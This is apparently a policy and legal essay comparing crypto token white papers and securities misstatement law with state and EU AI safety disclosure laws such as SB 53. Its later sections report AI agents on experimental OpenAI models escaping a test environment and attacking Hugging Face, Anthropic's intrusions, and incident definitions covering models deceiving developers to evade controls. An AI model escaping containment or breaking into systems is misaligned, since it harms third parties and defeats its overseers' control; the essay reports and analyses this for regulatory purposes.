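Airfox received only 174 claim forms and approved 163, according to the *Form 10-K* annual report that its legal entity, Carrier EQ, filed for the year to September 2021. The approved claims came to $3.3 million with interest, of which about $0.1 million remained unpaid because some claimants had not returned their tokens. Buyers recovered about a fifth of the money raised. Those who kept their tokens and never filed a claim could not sell them.

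Paragon never ran its refund process. At the end of 2018, weeks after agreeing to repay buyers, it had current assets of $95,659. The SEC's *In the Matter of Paragon Coin, Inc* (2022) describes how the SEC took back from the US Treasury the $175,000 that Paragon had paid toward its penalty and put it into a fund for buyers. The amount approved for distribution was about 1.4 percent of what Paragon had raised, or roughly $20 a buyer if split equally among all of them.

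Munchee's buyers did best because the SEC acted before the company had spent their money. For the others, disclosure came too late to help anyone decide whether to buy, but it left a reliable record. Researchers who studied other projects had to guess from tweets and websites whether anyone was still working on them, while anyone could learn from Airfox's filings what had happened to it. Carrier EQ's *Form 8-K* (2021), a notice of a major event, announced that the token project had ended on June 30, 2021 and that the tokens "were never fully developed". The company also took a liability of about $12.5 million linked to the project off its books and recorded the amount as income.

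Airfox blamed the law for the failure. It said registered tokens could no longer change hands freely, and that neither the United States nor Brazil, where it was then operating, had rules that would let it use them as planned. That is a difficulty for a token meant to circulate like money. But the date for the last milestone on Airfox's timeline had passed months before the SEC's order, so registration cannot be the whole reason the product was unfinished.

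### The European white paper rules

The European Union later wrote rules for the white paper. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to ordinary token sales since December 30, 2024. It covers tokens that are not securities under EU law. Stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value, have separate rules. Small sales and tokens for a service that already operates are exempt.

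A MiCA white paper must identify the seller and the people developing the project, and describe the token, its technology, its risks and the rights it gives. It must also state the applicable law, which most white papers of the boom left out. The seller must now also provide a roadmap, with past and future milestones and the planned use of the money.

The information must be fair, clear and not misleading, with no material omissions. A white paper cannot make claims about the token's future value, except to warn that the token may lose all its value. Advertising must be consistent with the white paper, so a seller could hardly promote a token as Munchee did.

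No authority approves a white paper in advance, and the seller must state this on the first page. The seller must also send the paper to a national regulator at least 20 working days before publication. If an important fact changes, the seller must publish an updated version and keep the old ones online for at least ten years. With a similar rule for AI safety frameworks, outsiders would not have to save copies to catch unannounced edits.

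MiCA gives buyers two remedies. A consumer who buys from the seller can withdraw within 14 days, without giving a reason, unless the token was already trading. A buyer who loses money because of misleading or incomplete information can also sue the seller and its managers, who cannot use the sale terms to exclude this liability. The buyer must show that the information influenced their decision to buy.

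The right to withdraw protects people who regret a hasty purchase, but it expires long before most projects could deliver anything, so it doesn't help if the product is late. If a token is for a service that doesn't exist yet, MiCA also limits its sale to 12 months, but it sets no deadline for building the service, and a missed milestone is not in itself a breach.

### The SEC's current view of token promises

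The SEC has since narrowed its approach. In a November 2025 speech, its chair, Paul Atkins, argued that most tokens are not themselves securities, although a company may sell one as part of an investment contract. He also argued that such a contract can end. The SEC adopted this position in a formal interpretation in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Interpretive Release on Crypto Assets Superseding 2019 Staff Framework* lists what the SEC now considers, including what the seller told buyers, when it told them and how specific its development plans were. The SEC does not consider enthusiasm from people with no link to the seller.

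A seller's promises can therefore bring a token sale under securities law, and later sales can fall outside it once those promises end. According to Bloomberg Government's *The SEC Drew New Crypto Lines. What Issuers Need to Consider Now*, this can happen when the seller has done the promised work, when it publicly announces that it will not do the work, or when so much time has passed that it clearly has not done the work and does not intend to. Airfox's June 2021 notice is the kind of announcement the SEC means. Ending the investment contract this way does not excuse a false statement in the original sale.

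The law firm Davis Polk expects market participants to struggle to compile every promise a token seller made, decide which ones led buyers to expect a profit, and judge whether the seller has fulfilled or abandoned each one. These questions could arise for about 10,000 existing tokens. The promises in an AI developer's safety framework need the same kind of sorting.

On August 18, 2026, the SEC also proposed two exemptions from registration. WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) describes one for start-ups that raise up to $5 million over four years and another for sales of up to $75 million. The $75 million limit applies to a 12-month period, and the public had until October 20 to comment (EconoTimes' *SEC Sets Oct. 20 Deadline for Comments on Crypto Offering Plan* (2026)). Law360's *SEC Proposes Long-Awaited Crypto Offering Exemptions* adds that, under a safe harbor, some projects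 would eventually no longer be subject to securities law. Airfox's and Paragon's offerings were small enough to have fallen under the $75 million limit.

The SEC's attention to specific plans gives sellers who want to avoid regulation a reason to stay vague, because a detailed roadmap makes it easier to show that buyers relied on the seller's work. Critics of the AI laws have found a similar incentive in them.

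### What three states require of AI developers

Securities law applies when someone sells an investment, whereas the state AI laws apply based on the size of the model and its developer, even if nobody has bought anything. Basing the laws on size makes sense because a model can harm people who never used it.

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the three laws, using the version of the New York law negotiated after the legislature's original vote. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place most of their duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Only a few companies currently qualify.

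| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above the computing threshold, with most duties for large ones | The same, except for academic research at accredited colleges and a state computing consortium | Developers above the computing threshold, with most duties for large ones |
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model | A safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit |
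| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Duty to follow the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Enacted in mid-2026, with audits from January 1, 2028 |

SB 53 requires a framework to address ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous abilities, the safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks from models that the developer uses only internally. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which is where OpenAI's 30-day clause comes from. Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a model, and most can include it in a system card. A large developer's report must summarize its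 risk assessment and explain how far outside evaluators took part.

The laws concern only catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, escape its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

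Some of the required information goes only to the state. Large developers send summaries of their risk assessments for internal models every three months, and California exempts these summaries and its incident reports from public records requests to protect trade secrets and public safety. According to KPMG, Illinois also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model there unless they file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. This requirement is the closest to registering a security.

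### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, published a month earlier, explains in detail how to meet them. A company that refuses to sign the code must show by other means that it complies with the law.

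The code's safety chapter also requires each developer to write its own framework, but it is more specific than SB 53 about what the framework must settle. It lists four risks that every signatory must consider, the same four that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers. The code also calls for measurable risk tiers, or another suitable standard where tiers would not work. That provision is probably why OpenAI has tiers, and why it was worth asking about the ones it left out of its system cards.

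Signatories give the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They only have to publish summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. The European regulator receives more information than California's does, but the public is entitled to less.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, order the provider to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw the model from the European market, and impose fines. It could use those powers to check the claims about encryption and testing that outsiders cannot check.

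### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

The state laws may not last in their present form. An executive order of December 11, 2025 called for a national AI policy and for limits on "onerous and excessive" state rules. On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a federal law. Congress can override state laws, but an executive order alone cannot. In August 2026, KPMG said it was still unclear whether the administration would challenge any of the three laws, and that their similar requirements could become a national standard in practice if Congress did not act.

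Congress could also copy SB 53. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued against this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), and quoted Governor Gavin Newsom, who had signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". The group's main complaint was that nobody has the job of checking whether developers comply.

### Who writes the standard

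The SEC set the questions Airfox had to answer in its Form 10, and many of them had definite answers, such as how much cash the company held and who ran it. SB 53 also sets the subjects a developer must address, but the developer decides what counts as a dangerous ability, which test would detect it and how much protection is enough, so a developer can comply with either weak or strict thresholds.

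Registration also had limits. Form 10 did not require Airfox to finish its app, and MiCA requires a seller to state its milestones but doesn't say what they should be. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because it requires the developer to do what its framework describes, while no securities rule required a token seller to complete its roadmap.

The vagueness objection arises from that duty. A developer that promises to run a named test every month breaks the law if it misses a month, but one that promises to test "as appropriate" can hardly break it. The law may therefore penalize the more careful company for being specific, which would give every company a reason to make vague promises. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment.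 It asks whether a law built on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk at all.

OpenAI's current framework fits the objection. OpenAI wrote it after SB 53 took effect and hedged its clauses on risk tiers and outside experts. But the ambiguous clause behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was in an older framework, which OpenAI had written as a voluntary policy, and Anthropic gave reasons unrelated to SB 53 for dropping its commitment to pause. A fair test would compare how many precise, dated commitments the same companies made before and after January 2026. Companies clearly have the incentive, but we won't know its effect until someone makes that comparison.

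Supporters of SB 53 reply that nobody yet knows enough to write a better standard. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded the law, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, praised the law's "evidence-generating transparency measures". The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust, but verify* (November 2026) argues that fixing the rules too early may entrench methods that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to avoid both problems, because the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and later laws can draw on the results.

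Singer also led the Carnegie study, so the endorsements are not independent. One of the study's writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the California agency that receives the incident reports. They know the subject well, but some now have a stake in how the law turns out.

Their argument is persuasive about tests and thresholds. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and a legislature could hardly have supplied one. The argument is less persuasive about wording, because a legislature can require precise commitments without choosing their content. MiCA requires milestones in this way, and the European code calls for measurable tiers.

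Vague frameworks also weaken the reply, because if a developer never states a threshold, nobody can learn from experience whether it was too high or too low. The Carnegie study treats the amount of detail in a framework as something California still has to decide, which suggests that the state could reduce the problem without a new law.

The evidence also has to reach someone who will check it. The Carnegie study describes the approach as giving government bodies the power to verify companies' claims, while Americans for Responsible Innovation says that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify them. The critics' description is more accurate, because no agency routinely inspects whether a developer followed its framework, although California's attorney general can sue and employees who report serious risks have legal protection. Enforcement starts with a press report, a whistleblower or the attorney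 general's own suspicion. California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, and it will be anonymized.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the 2026 intrusions

Incident reports should be the most valuable evidence that SB 53 produces, because they concern failures that companies would rather not publish. The first major test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. California officials said the intrusion did not meet the law's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

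SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident, and most of them require somebody to have been hurt.

| What counts as an incident | How the Hugging Face intrusion compares |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | The models entered another company's systems, and nobody was reported hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | The known harm was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
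| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control for a time, but nobody was reported hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The models got past a barrier, but that does not necessarily involve deceiving the developer |

Only the last kind can apply before anyone is harmed. The deception must be aimed at the developer, occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. Anthropic's four intrusions would also have had trouble meeting these conditions, since the company found no attempt at concealment.

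A high threshold can be defended because developers run huge numbers of tests, and an agency that received a report of every odd result could miss the important ones. The Carnegie study lists sorting incident reports among the main problems California has to solve. But an AI system that breaks into another company's computers without permission is more than a minor anomaly, and a definition that mostly requires an injury is poorly suited to a law meant to gather evidence before a catastrophe.

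Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has said that California should have kept his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed how much the risk had increased, but the absence of injuries would not have been enough to show that no report was required.

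The newer state laws do not close the gap. KPMG gives the same definition of a critical safety incident for all three states, so the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would only speed up reports of events that already qualify. The European code is broader because it calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if nobody is hurt. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, and a developer could argue that the exemption covers an escape from an internal test.

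## When a promise about the future is a false statement in law

A disclosure law can make a seller publish its plans, but a seller that misses a September launch promised in its roadmap may still have intended to launch on time when it made the promise. Under US securities law, whether a statement is false therefore depends on what was true when the seller made it. To prove a misstatement, a checker has to find a fact that existed at that time and that the seller misdescribed, such as the seller's own intention.

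### What a buyer or the SEC has to prove

The main fraud rule is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which covers securities whether or not the seller registered them. It forbids untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts that would make something the seller did say misleading if left out. The SEC has less to prove than a buyer who sues for damages.

| Element | What it means | Buyer suing under Rule 10b-5 | SEC |
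|---|---|---|---|
| Falsity | The statement was untrue or misleading when made | Must prove | Must prove |
| Materiality | A reasonable investor would probably consider the fact important | Must prove | Must prove |
| State of mind | The seller knew the statement was false or was reckless about it | Must prove | Must prove under Rule 10b-5, but carelessness is enough for parts of another fraud law, section 17(a) |
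| Reliance | The buyer acted on the statement | Must prove, though courts sometimes presume it | Need not prove |
| Loss | The misstatement caused the buyer to lose money | Must prove | Need not prove |

Token buyers had difficulty proving that they had relied on a false statement and that it had caused their loss. Someone who bought on a friend's tip might never have read the white paper. Courts can presume reliance when a security trades in an efficient market, because the price then reflects public statements, but a token on its first day of sale had no such market. Almost all tokens fell in price in 2018, so a seller could also argue that the crash, rather than a false statement, caused the buyer's loss.

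Buyers in a registered offering can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 over a false statement in the registration statement, the main filing for the sale, without proving intent to deceive. Most token sellers never filed one, so they avoided the strictest liability for what they told buyers, but they became liable for the unregistered sale itself.

### The safe harbor of 1995

Companies that publish forecasts risk a lawsuit each time one turns out wrong. *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a guide from the law firm Venable, explains that securities law has developed to let companies share good-faith projections without open-ended liability. Congress added a safe harbor for this purpose in 1995.

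The U.S. Code defines forward-looking statements to include management's plans and objectives for future operations, plans for products, and the assumptions behind them. A roadmap fits this definition. The company is not liable for such a statement if it labeled it as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could make the results differ. Even without warnings, the company is not liable if the statement was immaterial, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the executive who made or approved it actually knew it was false.

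Recklessness is normally enough for fraud, but it does not defeat this protection. Because the word "or" joins the conditions, good warnings could, on a literal reading, protect even a forecast that an executive knew was false.

The warnings have to be specific, though. The Securities Law Blog advises companies to name important risks, discuss events that have already made them more likely, and avoid boilerplate that would be true of any business. For example, "Our only cryptographer left in June and we have not replaced her" would help a token buyer judge the launch date, while "Software projects can be delayed" would be almost no help.

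Most token sellers could not use the safe harbor. It protects only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and people acting for them. It excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering or an offering by a partnership or limited liability company, and statements by issuers of penny stock. A company also loses the protection for three years after a court or agency finds that it broke the antifraud laws. The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, so it is no defense against the SEC. A seller that registered its token, as Airfox later did, could have claimed the safe harbor for its later forecasts if none of the exclusions applied.

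In a letter to the SEC, the law professor Amanda Rose argued that the exclusion for initial public offerings suppresses nearly all public projections in them and so harms reasonable investors. Her argument is plausible for established businesses, whose managers may have useful forecasts to share. But the token boom is some evidence for the exclusion, because sellers with no record of delivering anything published whatever projections they liked.

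### Warnings and sales talk

A seller outside the safe harbor can use an older, judge-made defense called the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. A forecast is not misleading under this doctrine if the same document contains enough warnings about it. The court reads the promise and the warnings together and asks whether they would have misled a reasonable reader. Venable says that private companies can use the doctrine as well as public ones, so it was available to token sellers.

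The doctrine covers forecasts, not present facts. A seller with no partner gains no protection by warning that its partner may withdraw. The warning misleads buyers further by implying that a partner exists.

Courts also disregard puffery, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. A seller can call its team "world-class" without much legal risk. In a 2015 case about Omnicare, a pharmacy company, the Supreme Court contrasted puffery with a "determinate, verifiable statement", and gave the example of a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, which anyone can check. The distinction rewards vagueness, as the AI framework laws may, because a seller that gives a number can be wrong.

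### When an opinion can be false

Many white papers state their claims as beliefs. The leading decision on statements of belief is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing home residents, had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over payments from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought Omnicare's shares argued that the contracts were illegal and that the statement was therefore false.

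The court disagreed. Someone who says "I think the coffee is hot" admits they could be wrong, and a sincere opinion that proves wrong is not a false statement of fact. But the court described three situations in which a seller can still be liable.

- **The seller does not hold the opinion.** "We believe" is a statement about the speaker's mind, and it is false if the speaker believes something else.
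- **The opinion contains a false fact.** If the chief executive believes her televisions are the sharpest "because we use a patented technology" that competitors lack, the patent has to exist.
- **The seller leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion.** A company that believes its conduct is lawful, but has never asked a lawyer or has ignored its lawyers' advice, may mislead investors who would expect it to have checked.

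The last of these has limits. The court would not require a company to mention that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues had none. It would take account of hedges elsewhere in the document, and it expected a precise claim to rest on more investigation than a loose one. The plaintiff must identify particular facts the company left out, which the court called "no small task for an investor". The court sent the case back for the lower courts to consider one such fact, an alleged warning from Omnicare's own lawyer about a particular contract. Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought the majority would find hidden factual claims in far too many statements of opinion.

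*Omnicare* concerned a registration statement, and the court stressed that investors expect considered judgments in such a formal document. They might expect less from a white paper. But the court also drew on the general law of misrepresentation, in which an opinion is especially likely to imply a factual basis when the speaker knows things the listener cannot find out. A developer writing about unfinished software is in that position, so the reasoning should carry over to technical claims in white papers. A buyer suing for fraud would still have to prove the developer's state of mind.

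### Half-truths and silence

Often the seller's offense, if any, is leaving something out. The Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) settled when private plaintiffs can sue under Rule 10b-5 over such omissions. A Macquarie subsidiary stored fuel oil containing about 3 percent sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5 percent limit for ships' fuel, starting in 2020, which threatened demand for that oil. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell about 41 percent.

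An investor, Moab Partners, argued that an SEC rule had required Macquarie to disclose known trends like this one, and that breaking the rule was enough for a fraud claim. The court unanimously rejected the argument because the part of Rule 10b-5 at issue covers half-truths but not pure omissions. In the court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents that he had dessert, and makes a pure omission if he says nothing. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules, and the court left open whether other parts of Rule 10b-5 might cover silence.

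For a token project, the decision means that a checker has to find a statement that the omitted fact makes misleading. Suppose a seller quietly abandons its main product. If it publishes nothing further, a buyer will struggle to base a fraud claim on its silence. If it publishes a progress report that lists four completed milestones and omits the abandoned product, the report may be a half-truth.

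The 1995 safe harbor does not create a duty to update a forecast. A roadmap that a seller honestly believed in January does not become fraudulent because the plan changed in June. But if the seller still uses that roadmap to attract new buyers in July, it is making the statement again, knowing that the plan has changed.

### REcoin

The first token sellers the SEC accused of fraud had few of these defenses, because they had lied about existing facts. In July 2017 Maksim Zaslavskiy, a Brooklyn businessman, launched a website for a token called REcoin, "The First Ever Cryptocurrency Backed by Real Estate". The sale opened on August 7. The SEC's *Complaint* (2017) compares what he told buyers with what he had done.

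| What Zaslavskiy told buyers | What the SEC alleged was true |
|---|---|
| Real estate in stable economies backed the token | He never bought any real estate |
| A team of lawyers, brokers and developers would invest the money | He had not hired or consulted any, and ran the company alone |
| Buyers had already purchased more than 2.8 million tokens | He had raised about $300,000, although 2.8 million tokens at the discounted price implied at least $2.3 million |
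| The tokens ran on a blockchain and used smart contracts | Nobody had developed a token, and buyers received none |
| The program code set aside up to 70 percent of profits for charity | There was no program code |
| REcoin fully complied with US law | He had never asked a lawyer |

Much of this was part of a promise that buyers would profit as the properties rose in value and demand for the token grew. The SEC did not need to prove that this forecast was too optimistic, because there were no properties to rise in value. It treated Zaslavskiy's later forecast of 10 to 15 percent returns the same way, alleging that his companies could not pay any returns because they had no real operations.

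The claim about legal compliance is close to the Supreme Court's example of a company that calls its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer. Zaslavskiy went further by listing the claim under "Our Guarantees", so he could not defend it as an opinion. Adding "we believe" would not have solved the problem, because he had no basis for the belief.

SEC staff first contacted REcoin's founder on August 15. About two days later he replaced the white paper with a version that dropped some of the false statements, but he did not correct them publicly. On September 11 he announced the end of the REcoin sale and blamed the US government for interfering. In testimony he gave a different reason, that the kind of token he had promised was "impossible to do" because real estate is too hard to sell quickly. His testimony helped to establish his state of mind and to show that the announcement was false.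 Checkers rarely get such direct evidence that a founder knew a plan could not work.

Zaslavskiy offered REcoin buyers a refund or a transfer into his next project, Diamond Reserve Club, with a 10 percent bonus. He called the new sale an "Initial Membership Offering" and said insured diamonds in secure storage backed the token. According to the SEC, he had not bought any diamonds or arranged storage, and this token did not exist either.

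The SEC sued Maksim Zaslavskiy on September 29, 2017 and obtained an emergency order freezing his assets and those of his companies. He later agreed to a civil settlement that left the amount he would have to pay to be decided later, according to FinanceFeeds' *SEC seeks Court's approval of settlement with Maksim Zaslavskiy, REcoin, DRC World*. In the criminal case, a federal judge sentenced him in November 2019 to 18 months in prison for conspiring to commit securities fraud and postponed the decision on repaying victims. The prosecutor called the scheme "an old-fashioned fraud camouflaged as cutting-edge technology", as quoted in the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York's *Brooklyn Businessman Sentenced to 18 Months' Imprisonment for Defrauding Investors* (2019).

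### Centra Tech

Unlike REcoin, Centra Tech issued a token, and the company raised about a hundred times as much money. According to the SEC (2018), it sold its Centra Token from about July 30 to October 5, 2017 and raised at least $32 million from thousands of investors. The money was meant to help build a set of financial products.

The most attractive of these was a debit card that would instantly convert cryptocurrency into dollars for spending. A start-up might hope to offer such a card one day. But Centra's founders, Sohrab Sharma and Robert Farkas, told buyers that Visa and Mastercard backed it, and the SEC alleged that the company had no relationship with either. The founders also falsely claimed a relationship with a bank, The Bancorp, and invented executives with impressive careers.

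These claims made the promise believable. A debit card depends on a payment network and usually a bank, so a reader who thought Centra had both would reasonably conclude that the hardest part was done. That is a good argument that the claims were material. They were also easy to test without reading any code or waiting for a launch date, because Visa would know whether it had a deal with Centra.

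Prosecutors brought separate criminal charges and arrested Sharma and Farkas. On April 20, 2018, the SEC (2018) added a third founder, Raymond Trapani, to its case. It accused the founders of misrepresenting whether their core products were viable, an allegation about the state of the technology at the time of the sale. The SEC's *Sohrab ("Sam") Sharma* (2022) records that all three men agreed to final judgments in the agency's case more than four years after the sale closed.

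In both cases, it was unusually easy to show that the statements were false. Neither case required a court to rule on the more common situation in which a real company publishes a launch date that its own engineers privately doubt.

### When only the roadmap failed

Cases that rest on a missed token roadmap alone are hard to find. Airfox could have been such a case, because it had already missed the last date on its timeline when the SEC acted, but the SEC charged it only with failing to register the sale.

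A fraud charge might still have succeeded. The SEC could prove the registration violation without showing what anyone at Airfox had believed, so it had little reason to attempt the harder case. But a fraud charge would have needed evidence beyond the missed deadline, such as an internal schedule from 2017 with a much later date. A buyer might instead sue for breach of contract, which does not depend on whether the seller was honest, but a court would have to accept that the white paper created a contract.

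### Four sentences from a white paper

The following sentences are invented, but white papers from the boom contained many like them. The seller in these examples is not a reporting company, so it has only the defenses that courts have developed.

| Sentence | What has to be false | Evidence that would show it | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The network will launch in the third quarter." | The seller's intention to launch then, or its belief that it could | Internal schedules, engineers' messages, a lack of staff or money for the work | It was a forecast with adequate warnings |
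| "We have signed a major retailer as a partner." | The existence of the agreement | The contract, or the retailer's answer | The agreement was real but looser than the buyer assumed |
| "We believe our software can serve a million users." | The belief, a fact included in it, or the basis a reader would expect | Test results from before publication | It was a sincere opinion |
| "Funds will be used only for development." | The seller's intention for the money | Budgets, side agreements, early payments to other accounts | The plan changed after the sale |

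#### The launch date

If the third quarter passes without a launch, the checker learns only that the forecast was wrong. The useful evidence dates from before the forecast was published. If the lead engineer had written that the network needed another 18 months, and the founder had replied that buyers didn't need to know, then the forecast misstated what the founder believed. General warnings about delay would be a weak defense, because the founder already expected a delay. If the engineer had instead said that the date was ambitious but possible, the case would probably fail.

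#### The partner

A claim to have a partner is the easiest of the four to check, since the agreement either existed on the day of publication or did not. It is harder to check when the meaning of "partner" is in doubt, because the seller may have signed up as an ordinary customer of the retailer or agreed only to hold talks. The claim would then be partly true, and the checker would have to show that the missing detail made it misleading. Materiality also depends on who the partner is. A partnership with the only company that could distribute the product is material, while one with a local print shop probably isn't.

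#### The belief

The checker should ask the seller what tests it had run. If the software had failed with 10,000 users the week before, the seller either did not believe the claim or left out a fact that a reasonable reader would want to know. If the seller had run no tests, leaving that out could still mislead, because a figure as specific as a million users suggests that someone had measured something. Mixed results would not be enough to make the claim a false statement in law, because the seller could weigh them honestly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

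#### The use of the money

The word "only" makes this sentence precise enough to test, but it still describes a plan. Spending on something else a year later does not prove that the plan was a lie. If the founder had already agreed to use a third of the proceeds to pay off a personal debt, the stated intention was false when it was made. A transfer to the founder's own account within days of the sale is strong circumstantial evidence of a false intention, and because blockchain payments are public, an outsider can sometimes trace it without a court order.

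In the sentences about the launch date and the money, what angers buyers happens after the sale, but the evidence of a false statement comes from before the sale or soon after. Failure to deliver is therefore rarely enough for a misstatement claim, but a false account of what the seller could do or meant to do at the time often is. Most of the evidence about intentions and test results is in the seller's own files, which the SEC can demand when it investigates. A private plaintiff normally cannot see those files until the case survives a motion to dismiss, and so has to find specific facts elsewhere, often from a former employee or an earlier government case.

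## Misstatement claims against AI developers

Unlike token buyers who thought a seller had lied to them, most people who depend on an AI developer's safety promises have no purchase to sue over. They need a law that makes the false statement itself an offense or lets someone sue on their behalf. In the United States, the main candidates are the false statement clause of California's SB 53, state consumer protection law and securities law. California used consumer protection law against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Two days later, Anthropic priced its initial public offering, which made its safety statements to investors subject to the strictest part of securities law.

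### The false statement clause in SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. It also bars a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make false statements about their "implementation of, or compliance with," their frameworks.

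The ban on false statements is wider than the duty to follow a framework, and it can apply to a blog post or a voluntary policy. Suppose a large developer's framework calls for a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer skips the test, it has failed to follow its framework. If it also writes in the system card that it ran the test, it has made a false statement about compliance. If the framework never called for the test but the developer falsely reports that the model passed one, it has misstated a catastrophic risk even though it broke no promise.

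SB 53 exempts a statement that the developer made "in good faith" and that was "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely believed that a test had taken place, but never asked the team responsible, might meet the first condition and fail the second. This standard is stricter than the one in the *Omnicare* decision, which protects most sincere opinions.

The exemption could have mattered in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's reply that it was confident it had complied with the law was arguably a statement about compliance with its framework. Even if a court preferred the Midas Project's reading of the disputed clause, OpenAI could argue that its own reading was honest and reasonable. Ambiguous wording would then make a mistaken claim of compliance easier to excuse, as well as making a breach harder to prove.

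SB 53 does not define "materially". Under securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, but SB 53 protects the public, so a court would have to decide whose judgment to apply. A specialist might care a great deal about a change in test procedure that an ordinary user would never notice.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. Neither Hugging Face nor a user could have used the clause against OpenAI. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill's backers traded away safety and liability provisions before it passed, after lobbying by the technology industry. One advantage of relying on the attorney general is that he can demand internal records before filing a case, but nobody else can sue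 if his office has other priorities.

No penalty action under SB 53 appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so no court has interpreted the clause or its exemption. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

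### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), a press release from the California Attorney General, describes a formal investigation of the incident and wider monitoring of whether AI companies obey California law. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI's foundation and operating company less than seven weeks later.

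California Attorney General Rob Bonta's central allegation is that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it tested dangerous models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* compares several of the company's assurances with what he alleges was happening. No court has ruled on these allegations.

| Assurance, as Bonta describes it | What he alleges was true | Records that could settle it |
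|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs of an escape for weeks, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face | Monitoring alerts, and logs of who read them |
| Its test environments were strong enough to prevent a breakout | The environment was flawed and exploitable | Security reviews from before July |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left out or removed safeguards during experiments, and broke its own policies | The policies, and the approval given for each experiment |

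The assurance about constant oversight looks like the best basis for a claim. If alerts went unread for weeks, oversight wasn't constant, and the logs should show it. "Appropriate safeguards" is much harder to prove false, because OpenAI can argue about what was appropriate, and a court might treat the phrase as praise too vague to mislead anyone.

The assurance about test environments should be easier to disprove than a token seller's promised launch date. If OpenAI said a barrier was strong enough to hold its models, and the models got through it without anyone having weakened it since, the breakout is good evidence that the statement was wrong when OpenAI made it.

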